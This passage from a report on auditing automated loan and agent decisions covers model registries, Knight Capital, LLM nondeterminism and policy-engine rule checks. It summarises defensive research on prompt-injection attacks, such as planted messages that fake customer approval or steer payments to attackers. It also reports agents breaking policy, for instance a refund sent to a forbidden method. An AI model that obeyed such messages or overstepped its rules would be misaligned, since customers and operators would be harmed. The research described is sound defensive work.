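Sealing gave even less protection against bugs. Horizon Online calculated branch accounts from separate working tables, not from the sealed messages, so the accounts could be wrong even when the log was correct. Recalculating the accounts from the log would have revealed many of these discrepancies. Jenkins said in 2015 that this was technically possible, but Fujitsu had no tools for it.

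The Post Office usually decided disputes using a separate management system, without looking at the sealed data. In October 2012 that system attributed the reversal of a £76.09 bill payment to the manager of the Lepton branch. The manager paid the Post Office but denied making the reversal, and hired a forensic accountant. When Fujitsu checked the audit data, it found that the manager was right. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds per request once the Post Office had used up its yearly allowance, which may have discouraged such checks. Fraser wrote that there is "little point in having audit data if it is not consulted", and did not accept the charges as an excuse.

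Fujitsu also normally deleted audit records after seven years until about 2014, so those from before 2007 were gone by the time of Jenkins's 2017 note. A manager convicted in 2003 could no longer use them to appeal.

Fraser regarded the audit data as a complete and accurate record, despite finding gaps and duplicates in the store. Later evidence suggests that this view was too generous, at least for the extracts Fujitsu supplied. In January 2024 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) heard about spreadsheets of audit data that Fujitsu had produced for an appeal by the former manager of the Apex Corner branch. Comparing them with a cheque report from April 2008, which the manager had kept, revealed a problem with 13 transactions. Gerald Barnes, a Fujitsu developer, called the data unreliable and, as The Independent reported, thought it "highly likely" that the error would have gone unnoticed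 without the manager's report.

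## Which model made the decision, and can it be run again?

Even a log that nobody has tampered with identifies the model only by a label, such as "version 3.2". An auditor also needs to know which file the label stood for on the day of the decision, how the bank made that file, and whether the bank can still run it. This information belongs in the model registry.

### What a registry entry contains

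An entry for the loan model might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version identity | Credit model 3.2, for personal loans up to 25,000 euros |
| File digest | SHA-256 hash of the model file, starting 5e90 |
| Training data | Loans granted from 2018 to 2022, copy of 2 May 2025 |
| Training code | Revision a41f |
| Test results | Of test applicants with scores near 0.18, 17% failed to repay |
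| Approver | Head of model validation, 14 July 2025 |
| Deployment status | Live from 1 September 2025; retired 5 October 2026 |
| Rollback target | Version 3.1 |

The entry starts in May 2025, when the developers train the model. They keep a fixed copy of the training data and note the exact revision of the code, because the original data and the code will have changed by the time anyone asks about them. The finished model is a file, and its hash identifies it more reliably than its name does, because someone could save a different file as "credit model 3.2".

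In June a second team tests the model on loans that the developers did not use. The head of validation approves it in July for one kind of loan, and the bank starts using it in September. It is still live on 3 March 2026, when the caseworker approves the 12,000-euro loan. By October defaults have begun to exceed the model's predictions, so the bank switches to version 3.3 and marks 3.2 as retired. It keeps the entry and the file, since borrowers may dispute old decisions for years. It also keeps the dates of each status so that an auditor can tell which version was live in March.

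The rollback target is the version the bank would return to if version 3.2 caused problems. Choosing it in advance saves time in an emergency, but the older version must still work with current data. If the bank has switched from yearly to monthly income figures since it last used version 3.1, that version would treat the monthly figures as yearly ones and greatly underestimate applicants' incomes.

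The log entry should contain the model file's hash as well as the version number, and the scoring server should compute that hash from the file it has loaded. A version number copied from a settings file shows only which model the engineers meant to run.

A model's lineage is the chain from training data to deployed model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on adapting large language models, describes a registry that covers five stages: two rounds of training, file format conversion, deployment and testing. As soon as each stage finishes, the software records what that stage used, storing one copy beside the model and another in a central registry. The system treats a running service's name and address only as an entry point, because engineers can put a new model behind the same name.

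The registry also grades the links between stages. A link is exact if the later stage read the record the earlier stage wrote. It is weaker if the software only found that the later stage loaded a model from the folder where the earlier one had saved it, since someone could have overwritten the file in between. If there is too little information, the registry marks the link as missing. Test scores are linked to a model through its deployment record. If the person running a test does not supply that record, the test still works, but nobody can automatically trace its scores to a particular model.

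There is little evidence on how well such registries work over time. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and lineage tools for machine learning. Many proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic working conditions.

### Knight Capital: when the running code is not the intended code

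On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million because one of its servers was running old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power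 Peg on.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

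From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails warning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares were piling up had a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the router.

Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the old function started there too. The earlier code had been harmless only while nobody sent it flagged orders. A rollback therefore has to restore code, settings and inputs that worked together. The bank would face the same problem with version 3.1 and monthly incomes.

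The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. A registry alone would not have been enough, because its entry for the new code would have been correct even though the eighth server was running different code. Knight needed a person or a program to compare the code on each server with the approved version, which software can do in seconds by comparing hashes. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, far less than its trading losses (SEC, 2013).

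### An agent needs a version for every part

If an agent handles the loan, the result depends on the language model, but also on the prompt, the tools, the documents it retrieves and settings such as the temperature. The bank could change any of these without changing the model. An employee might edit the prompt so that the agent accepts older payslips, a new release of the credit-file tool might report debts in thousands of euros, or the lending policy might change overnight. In each case, the log would list the same model before and after the change.

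The parts also depend on one another in ways that ordinary software tools do not check. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) give several examples in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. In one, an agent finds documents through a search index, which an embedding model builds by turning each passage into a list of numbers. The agent must use the same embedding model for its searches. If an engineer replaces that model without rebuilding the index, the agent may retrieve the wrong passages without any error message. In another, a prompt relies on the model to answer in a certain format, which a new model may not follow.

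The bank can give the whole combination a release number. Release 7 of the loan agent would mean one exact model, one prompt, one version of each tool, one copy of the lending policy, one search index and one set of settings. Any change would create release 8. The log could then store a single number for all the fixed parts, plus whatever the agent fetched for each applicant.

Meta already does something similar with Diviner, an agent that looks for the causes of failures in the company's computer systems. According to *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent may use only registered instructions and tools. The registries record each item's owner, version, origin and validation, and which versions the agent used in each investigation. Before engineers change an instruction, they replay past cases with the new version, and the instruction's owner must approve the change.

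### Hosted models can change or disappear

Many organisations do not have a copy of the language model they use. They send requests to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and name the model they want. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer model at any time. Others are snapshots, which always refer to the same version. For example, "gpt-4o" is an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" is a snapshot.

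A model alias in a log may be of little use to an auditor, because the model it refers to can change. OpenAI offers an alias called "chat-latest", which points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company redirected the alias on 24 June and again on 7 October. A bank that used it all year would have used at least three models under one name.

Two studies measured how often open-source Python projects that use language models call one without fixing its version. Both classed this as a "code smell", a habit that makes software worse without being an outright bug. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) found such calls in 72 of 200 projects, or 36%. The larger follow-up, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), found them in 381 of 692, or 55%. In 44% of the projects,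 at least one call also left the temperature unset, so the provider's default applied.

The two samples differ, so the increase from 36% to 55% does not show that programmers became more careless. The first study's own search took only projects with more than 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, while the second accepted projects with only three. Both used an automatic detector that examines one file at a time and can miss a version set in another file. When Chenail-Larcher and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 87% of the detector's warnings about unpinned models were right, and it had found 86% of the real cases. A single unpinned call, even in a test file, was enough for a project to be counted. The studies show that leaving models unpinned is common in open-source code, but banks and public agencies may do better or worse.

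It is not always obvious which model names are fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, older snapshots have a date in the name, and the same name without the date is an alias. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, names such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" are fixed even though they have no date. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that returns the fixed name behind an alias. It is still safer to use the fixed name in the call itself, because an alias could switch to a different model between the lookup and the decision.

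A model with a fixed name can still behave differently over time. Anthropic promises not to change the model's weights or configuration, but it can change the surrounding systems, such as the safety classifiers and the software that picks the next word. It warns that these updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Customers have no version number for these systems to record in a log.

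Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI is due to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the date in its name. If the bank's agent had used this model to approve the loan in March 2026, the bank could no longer rerun the decision when the borrower stopped paying a year later. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later. Some customers may be able to buy continued access. Otherwise, an organisation that must be able to rerun old decisions needs a model whose weights it can download and keep.

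The same goes for prompts. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, but set the service to end on 30 November 2026. An organisation whose log contained only a reference to such a prompt would need its own copy of the text.

### Why the same model can give different text

The model's text may differ from one run to the next even if the bank has kept the weights, the prompt, the tool results and the settings. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token.

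The reason is that computers store the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it goes from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large language model performs billions of additions for each token. When the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that affects everything it writes afterwards.

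Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced differences between repeated runs of the same prompt mainly to the way servers batch requests. Engineers had often blamed the chips, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. A server saves time by processing several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the software divides up the sums. Processing exactly the same batch again would give exactly the same numbers, but the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a customer can't see or control.

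In the company's experiment, a large open model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

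In ordinary use, a language model can still give different text for the same prompt at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) notes that many tests of language models still wrongly assume the text will always be the same. Processing each request alone does not fully solve the problem, because servers also reuse saved parts of earlier calculations. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied the differences this reuse causes by sending requests one at a time. It also cites measurements in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

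For a loan, it matters whether the decision changes or only the wording. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. If the agent is almost certain to write "approve" at the end, rounding will not change that. The decision is more likely to change for borderline applicants, who are also the most likely to dispute it. Long working text adds to the risk. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a text of 2,000 tokens would have about an 18% chance of at least one change, which might alter the agent's later reasoning.

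This affects conventional scoring models much less. Adding numbers in a different order might change a score from 0.18 to 0.1800001, which would affect the decision only if the score were almost exactly at the cut-off. An auditor can therefore accept a replay that matches to, say, four decimal places. The same tolerance can't be applied to text, because a single different word can reverse a decision.

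### What exact replay costs

Software that always adds numbers in the same order is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a small model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

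That average covers only the two faster of LMSYS's three test configurations. The third was 45% to 55% slower than normal. The tests also ran with SGLang's reuse of earlier calculations switched off, so they do not show what an organisation that normally relies on it would lose. At the time, the repeatable mode did not work with models that split their work among specialised sub-networks, as many of the largest do.

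SGLang's repeatable mode also works at temperatures above zero. The software derives its random choices from a seed, a starting number that the user supplies, so the same input and seed always give the same text. The bank would only have to add the seed to the log.

The bank must use the repeatable mode for the original decision as well as the replay. If the agent approved the loan in normal mode, as part of a batch of unknown size, rerunning it in repeatable mode would give the same answer every time, but not necessarily the original one. The slowdown therefore applies to every live decision. This hardly matters for a bank with 1,000 applications a day, but a company that handles millions of requests would need many more chips.

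The bank would also have to preserve the software and the type of chip, because either can affect the rounding. There is a lot of software to preserve. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems depended on 11,508 packages. Engineers can save a complete copy of the installed software, but they can't do the same for a type of chip that is no longer on sale.

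In a replay, the agent should receive the stored results of its tool calls instead of calling the tools again. The applicant's credit file will have changed since March, and a call to the live payment system might pay out the loan a second time.

Most organisations will find it cheaper to log the original text in full and give up on reproducing it exactly. They can still learn something by running the case, say, 50 times. If the agent approves the loan every time, the decision probably did not depend on chance. If it approves 30 times and refuses 20, the applicant has good grounds to ask for a human review. (An investigator can also change one input in each run to see what affects the result, a method that a later section discusses.)

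### What a signature on a model proves

A developer can sign a model file just as logging software can sign entries, so the bank can check where the file came from and that nobody has changed it since. A signature protects against a swapped file, but not against one that was harmful from the start. Cesarano and Monperrus mention that in February 2024 researchers exposed about a hundred harmful models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Loading one of them ran an attacker's code on the user's computer.

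A signature also doesn't prove how the developer made the model. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and see whether the hash matches. Some model training can be repeated too. A bank can refit a simple scorecard from the stored data and compare the points, and LMSYS reported full reproducibility for one training method on a model with 8 billion parameters. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far when they argue that the rebuild check fails for trained models because nobody can repeat the training bit for bit. But where training can't be repeated, a matching hash doesn't show whether the developer used the stated data and methods, so buyers of the largest models still have to trust the developer's account.

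### Bank practice and the limits of registration

US bank regulators ask for less than they used to. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, which no longer calls for a firm-wide inventory of models. It describes an inventory as common industry practice and says an effective one contains enough information to understand the models' risks, but it does not list required fields. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, so examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

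The guidance does not cover generative AI, agentic AI or fixed rules. A bank could therefore follow it exactly, listing version 3.2 in its inventory but omitting the 90-day rule and the loan agent, although either could decide what happens to an applicant. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulator of national banks adopted the same guidance and withdrew the 1997 bulletin with instructions for managers to review overrides of credit scores. The regulator also said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

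Registering a model doesn't prove its quality, even when a regulator requires it, because an entry can be complete and accurate for a bad model. The parts of Meta's Diviner agent have versions, owners and approvals, yet Ghosh and colleagues report that it found the exact cause of a failure in only 45% of the cases they scored. The registries help Meta find which instruction caused an error, but someone still has to compare the agent's answers with what happened.

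The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, and recommends considering further analysis before extending a model to a new purpose. Suppose the bank starts using version 3.2 for loans to small businesses. The hash still matches, and the test results and approval are still genuine, but the tests covered personal loans, so nobody knows whether a score of 0.18 is meaningful for a small-business loan. The bank could prevent this by having the policy engine compare each application with the use approved in the registry and refer any that fall outside it to a person.

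## What can a rule check guarantee?

The registry may limit version 3.2 to personal loans, but this limit has no effect until a program applies it to each case. A rule check applies the limit after the scoring model or agent proposes an action, such as a refusal or a payment, and before that action is carried out.

This works for agents because a language model can't pay out a loan by itself. It can only write a request that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request, and it can run the check first. The check's result doesn't depend on how the model reasons or whether someone has tricked it, as long as the check doesn't get its facts from the model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads the customer's records directly and ignores the agent's claims about them. If a planted message says the customer has already approved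 a payment, the agent may request it, but the check looks for the approval in the records.

Tools often lack rule checks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied agents on tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. The test's airline cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

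### Policy engines

A policy engine keeps a company's rules together instead of in each tool, so staff can read, test and change them without changing the rest of the software. The engine cannot block an action itself, so the program that calls it must wait for its decision and enforce it.

Rule engines use different languages. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) lists several that researchers have tried with agents. Cedar is a language for permissions, and Datalog derives new facts from stored ones. SMT solvers check whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The paper's own system uses simpler code and decides within microseconds, without calling a language model.

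### Five kinds of check

**Input and schema validation** checks the form of a request, for example that the tool it calls exists and that the loan amount is a positive number. It catches malformed requests but not a well-formed request to pay the wrong person.

**Preconditions** are facts that must hold before a tool runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions, but when a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on PayPal, it tried to send the refund there. The paper's system, Agent-C, checked the refund against the order record and blocked it.

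**Access rights** determine who may do what to which record. Before cancelling a ticket, the software can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. Missing authority was the most common reason for LeanGuard to stop a call on tau2-bench. It accounted for 572 of 1,702 stopped calls, including 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 actions on something the customer didn't own (some calls fell into both groups).

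**Order-of-action rules** require one step to come before another. Agent-C, for example, can require an agent to identify the customer before opening an order. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator *once* means that something happened earlier, so a bank's rule might be "pay out loan x only if *once* approved(x)". The rule specifies loan x because approval of one loan must not permit payment of another. *MENTOR* (2026) likewise ties its rules to particular values, such as the two cities in a train booking.

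**Data-flow tracking** records where information came from and limits where it may go. In a simple version, Yu and colleagues let an agent pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. This blocks payment to an account that appears only in a planted message, however persuasive the message is. In a simulated bank, their rules cut the success rate of such attacks from 46.5% to zero in 288 attempts. But the agent also couldn't pay a genuine bill if the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

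### The loan rule as a formula

The bank's rule forbids automatic refusal when the income data are over 90 days old. Let R mean "the system proposes a refusal" and let d be the age of the data in days. The rule is then:

pass ⇔ ¬(R ∧ d > 90)

A proposal fails if it is a refusal based on data over 90 days old; otherwise it passes. For the 12,000-euro loan, R is true and d is 120, so both conditions in the brackets hold. The proposal fails, and the engine refers the case to a caseworker.

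| Proposal | Age of data | R ∧ d > 90 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 120 days | True | Refer |
| Refuse | 60 days | False | Allow |
| Approve | 120 days | False | Allow |
| Refuse | Missing | No value | Depends on the engine |

The last row can cause trouble if the software treats a missing date as "not over 90", because the refusal then goes out. LeanGuard distinguishes an error from a false condition and blocks the action if any relevant fact is missing. Reddy and colleagues instead let the action go ahead if one of their checks crashes, because they didn't want faulty checks to block legitimate requests. That may suit an experiment, but it means the rule isn't enforced when the check breaks.

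Real policies combine many rules. LeanGuard allows an action only if at least one rule permits it, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no error occurs. Sankar and colleagues wrote the system in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that its decisions follow this definition for every policy and every history of events. The proof therefore excludes mistakes in evaluating the rules, though the rules themselves may still be wrong.

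### How much of a policy can rules enforce?

The broadest study of this question, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 85% contained no requirement precise enough to verify. 61% had no stated requirements at all, and 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks had verifiable rules, and the remaining five were unclear. These figures describe researchers' tests, and companies' own policies may be more precise.

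Of 126 relevant requirements in three benchmarks, symbolic checks, meaning explicit logic in program code, could enforce 93 (74%). The benchmarks were the airline part of tau2-bench; CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for drivers; and MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. Simple measures, such as comparing a request with the database or showing the user a fixed confirmation question, were enough for 88 of the 93 (95%). The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or data-flow tracking.

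The 74% depends on the mix of policies. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had language models write one, and only 34 of its 57 requirements were enforceable. In the two policies that came with their benchmarks, 59 of 69 requirements (86%) were enforceable. Most of the unenforceable requirements concerned tone, invented information, common sense or following a set sequence of steps, such as asking for the customer's details before those of the trip. For example, the airline's agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and no formula captures every way of asking. The airline could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would be a different, cruder rule.

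Finally, they ran agents with and without the checks. The agents had the full policy in their instructions both times.

| Test and model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Below 0.01 |
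| Medical records, GPT-5, general web tools | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Medical records, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% | Below 0.01 |

When simulated users tried to get the medical agent to break a rule, violations rose to 62% with the specific tools and 78% with the general ones. Across all the tests, between 20% and 78% of runs without checks broke a rule that software could have enforced. Some of these runs may have been harmless, because Hong and colleagues also counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply a fact that the check needed, such as the customer's ID.

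The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checks had no effect. Success rose in all five comparisons, but only two of the increases were statistically significant. The airline test has 50 tasks, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. The results are some evidence that checks make agents more useful, and stronger evidence that checks need not make them less useful.

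The paper gives a violation rate of zero with the checks on, but the rate has to be zero because the same rules define a violation and block it. Yu and colleagues ran a harder test by counting violations with a separate encoding of the policy. Among actions that changed the database, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop.

Other studies disagree about whether checks improve task success. Reddy and colleagues' checks raised it from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks, and the gain was almost the same in a repetition with three times as many runs. Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. With LeanGuard, success fell significantly, from 72.7% to 68.9%, when the system only blocked forbidden actions. When it also told the agent which rule it had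 broken, success was 70.9%, which did not differ significantly from the rate without checks. A block prevents a wrong result, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same check repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

### Rules in the prompt and models as guards

Many organisations put their rules in the agent's prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever a hard mechanism is available. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with requests designed to make an agent break rules on matters such as spending limits and access to records. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out a forbidden action in over 98% of these cases without the rules, and in 13% to 15% with the rules in its prompt. With the rules, it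 also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

A second model can act as a guard that reads the policy and judges each proposed action. In this role, GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 let forbidden actions through in 10% to 17% of cases. Shang and colleagues then trained a smaller model for this role, which let them through in about 8% of cases and wrongly blocked 6% to 7% of legitimate cases. The comparison with the prompted agent is imperfect because the guards judged a fixed set of proposals, whereas the agent could change its plan.

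Shang and colleagues did not test the guards against a complete set of executable rules. Such rules would probably have done well, because the researchers kept only test cases that a program could classify as permitted or forbidden. They intend their guard for policies that nobody has yet turned into code, where it has an advantage.

Models apply policies less accurately when the rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy, and asked them to list exactly the rules that the chatbot had broken. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules added exceptions or conditions to others, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. A typical list contained about six rules, and a single mistake made the whole list wrong.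 A common error was to apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit it, while overlooking context that ruled it out.

A policy engine avoids that error because it evaluates an exception the same way every time. But the rules in SafePyramid concern what a chatbot says, so someone would still have to judge whether a conversation met each condition. The benchmark shows that models apply complicated policies unreliably, but it doesn't show that formulas could replace them for this task.

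### A study in which checks had no significant effect

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, November 2026) reports on 2,160 conversations from the airline and shop parts of tau2-bench. Without checks, agents changed the database in 11.1% of conversations when they should have changed nothing. Adding checks did not significantly reduce this rate. In the shop, the checks may even have done harm. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 17 outcomes were right only without the checks and 4 were right only with them, though this difference was not significant after Im corrected for running eight tests.

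Im's results probably conflict with the other studies mainly because Im's checks did not use explicit rules. Instead, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, made each decision from the policy and a shortened conversation that kept at most 800 characters of each message. In one case, the status of an order appeared at character 950, so the model repeatedly rejected a legitimate change and the system ended the conversation. In another, the shortening removed the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. In the shop, 59% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% for the airline, which may explain why the checks did worse in the shop. Im traced this fault in two conversations but did not measure how much of the overall result it caused. Reddy and colleagues' checks read such facts directly from the database.

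Im tested three versions of the checks, and only the strictest could block a change. The first recorded an objection, and the second let the change through if the agent's retries failed. The main comparison used the strictest version, so the other two versions' inability to block changes doesn't explain why that comparison showed no benefit.

Without checks, agents in the shop made forbidden changes in only 0.8% of conversations, so there was also little to prevent there. Reddy and colleagues found no gain in the shop either, because its tools already reject many forbidden changes. Yu and colleagues did find a gain, but they also counted changes the customer had not confirmed, and the tools probably don't check for confirmation.

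Im's results therefore provide little evidence about explicit rules, but they give reason for caution about using models to check other models. Im also had models review finished conversations. In a sample of 120, human reviewers had confirmed 11 forbidden changes, and GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, even when given the policy. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human reviewers considered entirely correct. A simple program that checked whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred caught all 11 and failed only 2 of the 55. But someone had to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, and the program could not determine whether an expected change was the right one.

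### Where the guarantee ends

Sankar and colleagues guarantee that the agent can't do anything the rules deny, as long as the check receives accurate facts and every consequential action passes through it.

A system can bypass a rule check if it has another way to produce the same effect. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because the orders never passed through it. A bank can reduce this risk by giving the payment system's password only to the program that runs the check, not to the agent. General-purpose tools are harder to control because one command can do almost anything. In a test with simulated attacks, 13% of the calls that LeanGuard stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't determine, such as a command line.

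Blocking everything doubtful also stops some legitimate work. In the same test, LeanGuard let agents read certain records but not change any. The success rate of attacks by the user fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing a record.

A rule check can give the wrong result if its input facts are false, even if nothing bypasses it. If the customer file says the income data is 30 days old when it is really 120, the formula allows the refusal. Consent is especially difficult to establish. LeanGuard can prove that its records contain an unused confirmation for a particular action, but not that the software correctly understood what the customer said. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

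Even when its facts are accurate and it can't be bypassed, a rule check guarantees only what its rules cover. LeanGuard checks an agent's actions but not its words, so an agent that can't approve a loan can still tell the applicant that the bank has approved it. In simulated customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of cases with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. Yu and colleagues' payment rule permitted payments to people the user had paid before, and in 8 of the 288 attacks the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to such a person.

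A pass applies to one action under one version of the rules. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) stress this in *ADMITBench* for advice on running industrial plants. A pass also does not show that the rules are right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that determinism is not the same as correctness. For example, the bank's 90-day rule covers only refusals, so if the model had proposed to approve the loan on the same 120-day-old data, the check would have let the approval through every time.

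## Are the rules themselves right?

Rules can go wrong at three points. The written policy may be wrong, like the bank's 90-day rule, which overlooks approvals. The policy may be right but programmed incorrectly. For example, if the policy counts the 90 days from the date on the payslip but the program counts from the day the bank received it, an old payslip that arrived yesterday passes as new. Or the policy may be right and programmed correctly, but the software may misread the case, for example by taking "03/02/2026" on a scanned payslip as 2 March when the employer meant 3 February.

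These errors need different remedies. Comparing the code with the policy would reveal the programmer's mistake, but not that the managers forgot about approvals. Both kinds of translation matter more now that companies use language models to turn policy documents into logic and individual cases into facts that the logic can use.

### From a policy document to logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. It checks the words that LeanGuard does not. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works.

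The company uploads its policy, and ARc splits the text into passages. A language model looks for rule-like statements in each passage and writes them as variables and logical rules. For a park's admission prices, one variable records whether it is low season, and a rule sets the low-season admission fee at 75% of the base fee. If the model writes a malformed rule, the software sends it back with the error message. ARc then combines the rules from all the passages and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.

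Next, an expert can vet the result, though the service doesn't require it. ARc warns about unused variables and contradictory rules. It also displays the rules as "if ... then" sentences, which it builds from templates so that a language model can't introduce new mistakes.

The expert can also run tests, which help tell the two translation errors apart. When the expert writes a test question in English, a wrong result may come from the rules or from the translation of the question. ARc can also generate test cases directly from the rules, with no English to translate, so if the expert disagrees with one of those results, the rules must be wrong.

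An and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy, and it took several person-hours. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The model had turned the opening statement into a rule without exceptions, so one rule denied these passengers a refund and another granted it, a contradiction that software can find.

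A rule check can't settle what an ambiguous policy means. Ryanair's policy allows refunds when a departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. Only the airline can decide that, and if nobody asks it, the rule will follow whichever interpretation the model produced.

Reading every rule carefully gives the best assurance, but it soon becomes impractical. ARc produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

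### From an answer to a verdict

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (the claim to check). A solver compares the translations by logical meaning, so they can be written differently and still match. By default, ARc reports the translation as ambiguous unless all three agree.

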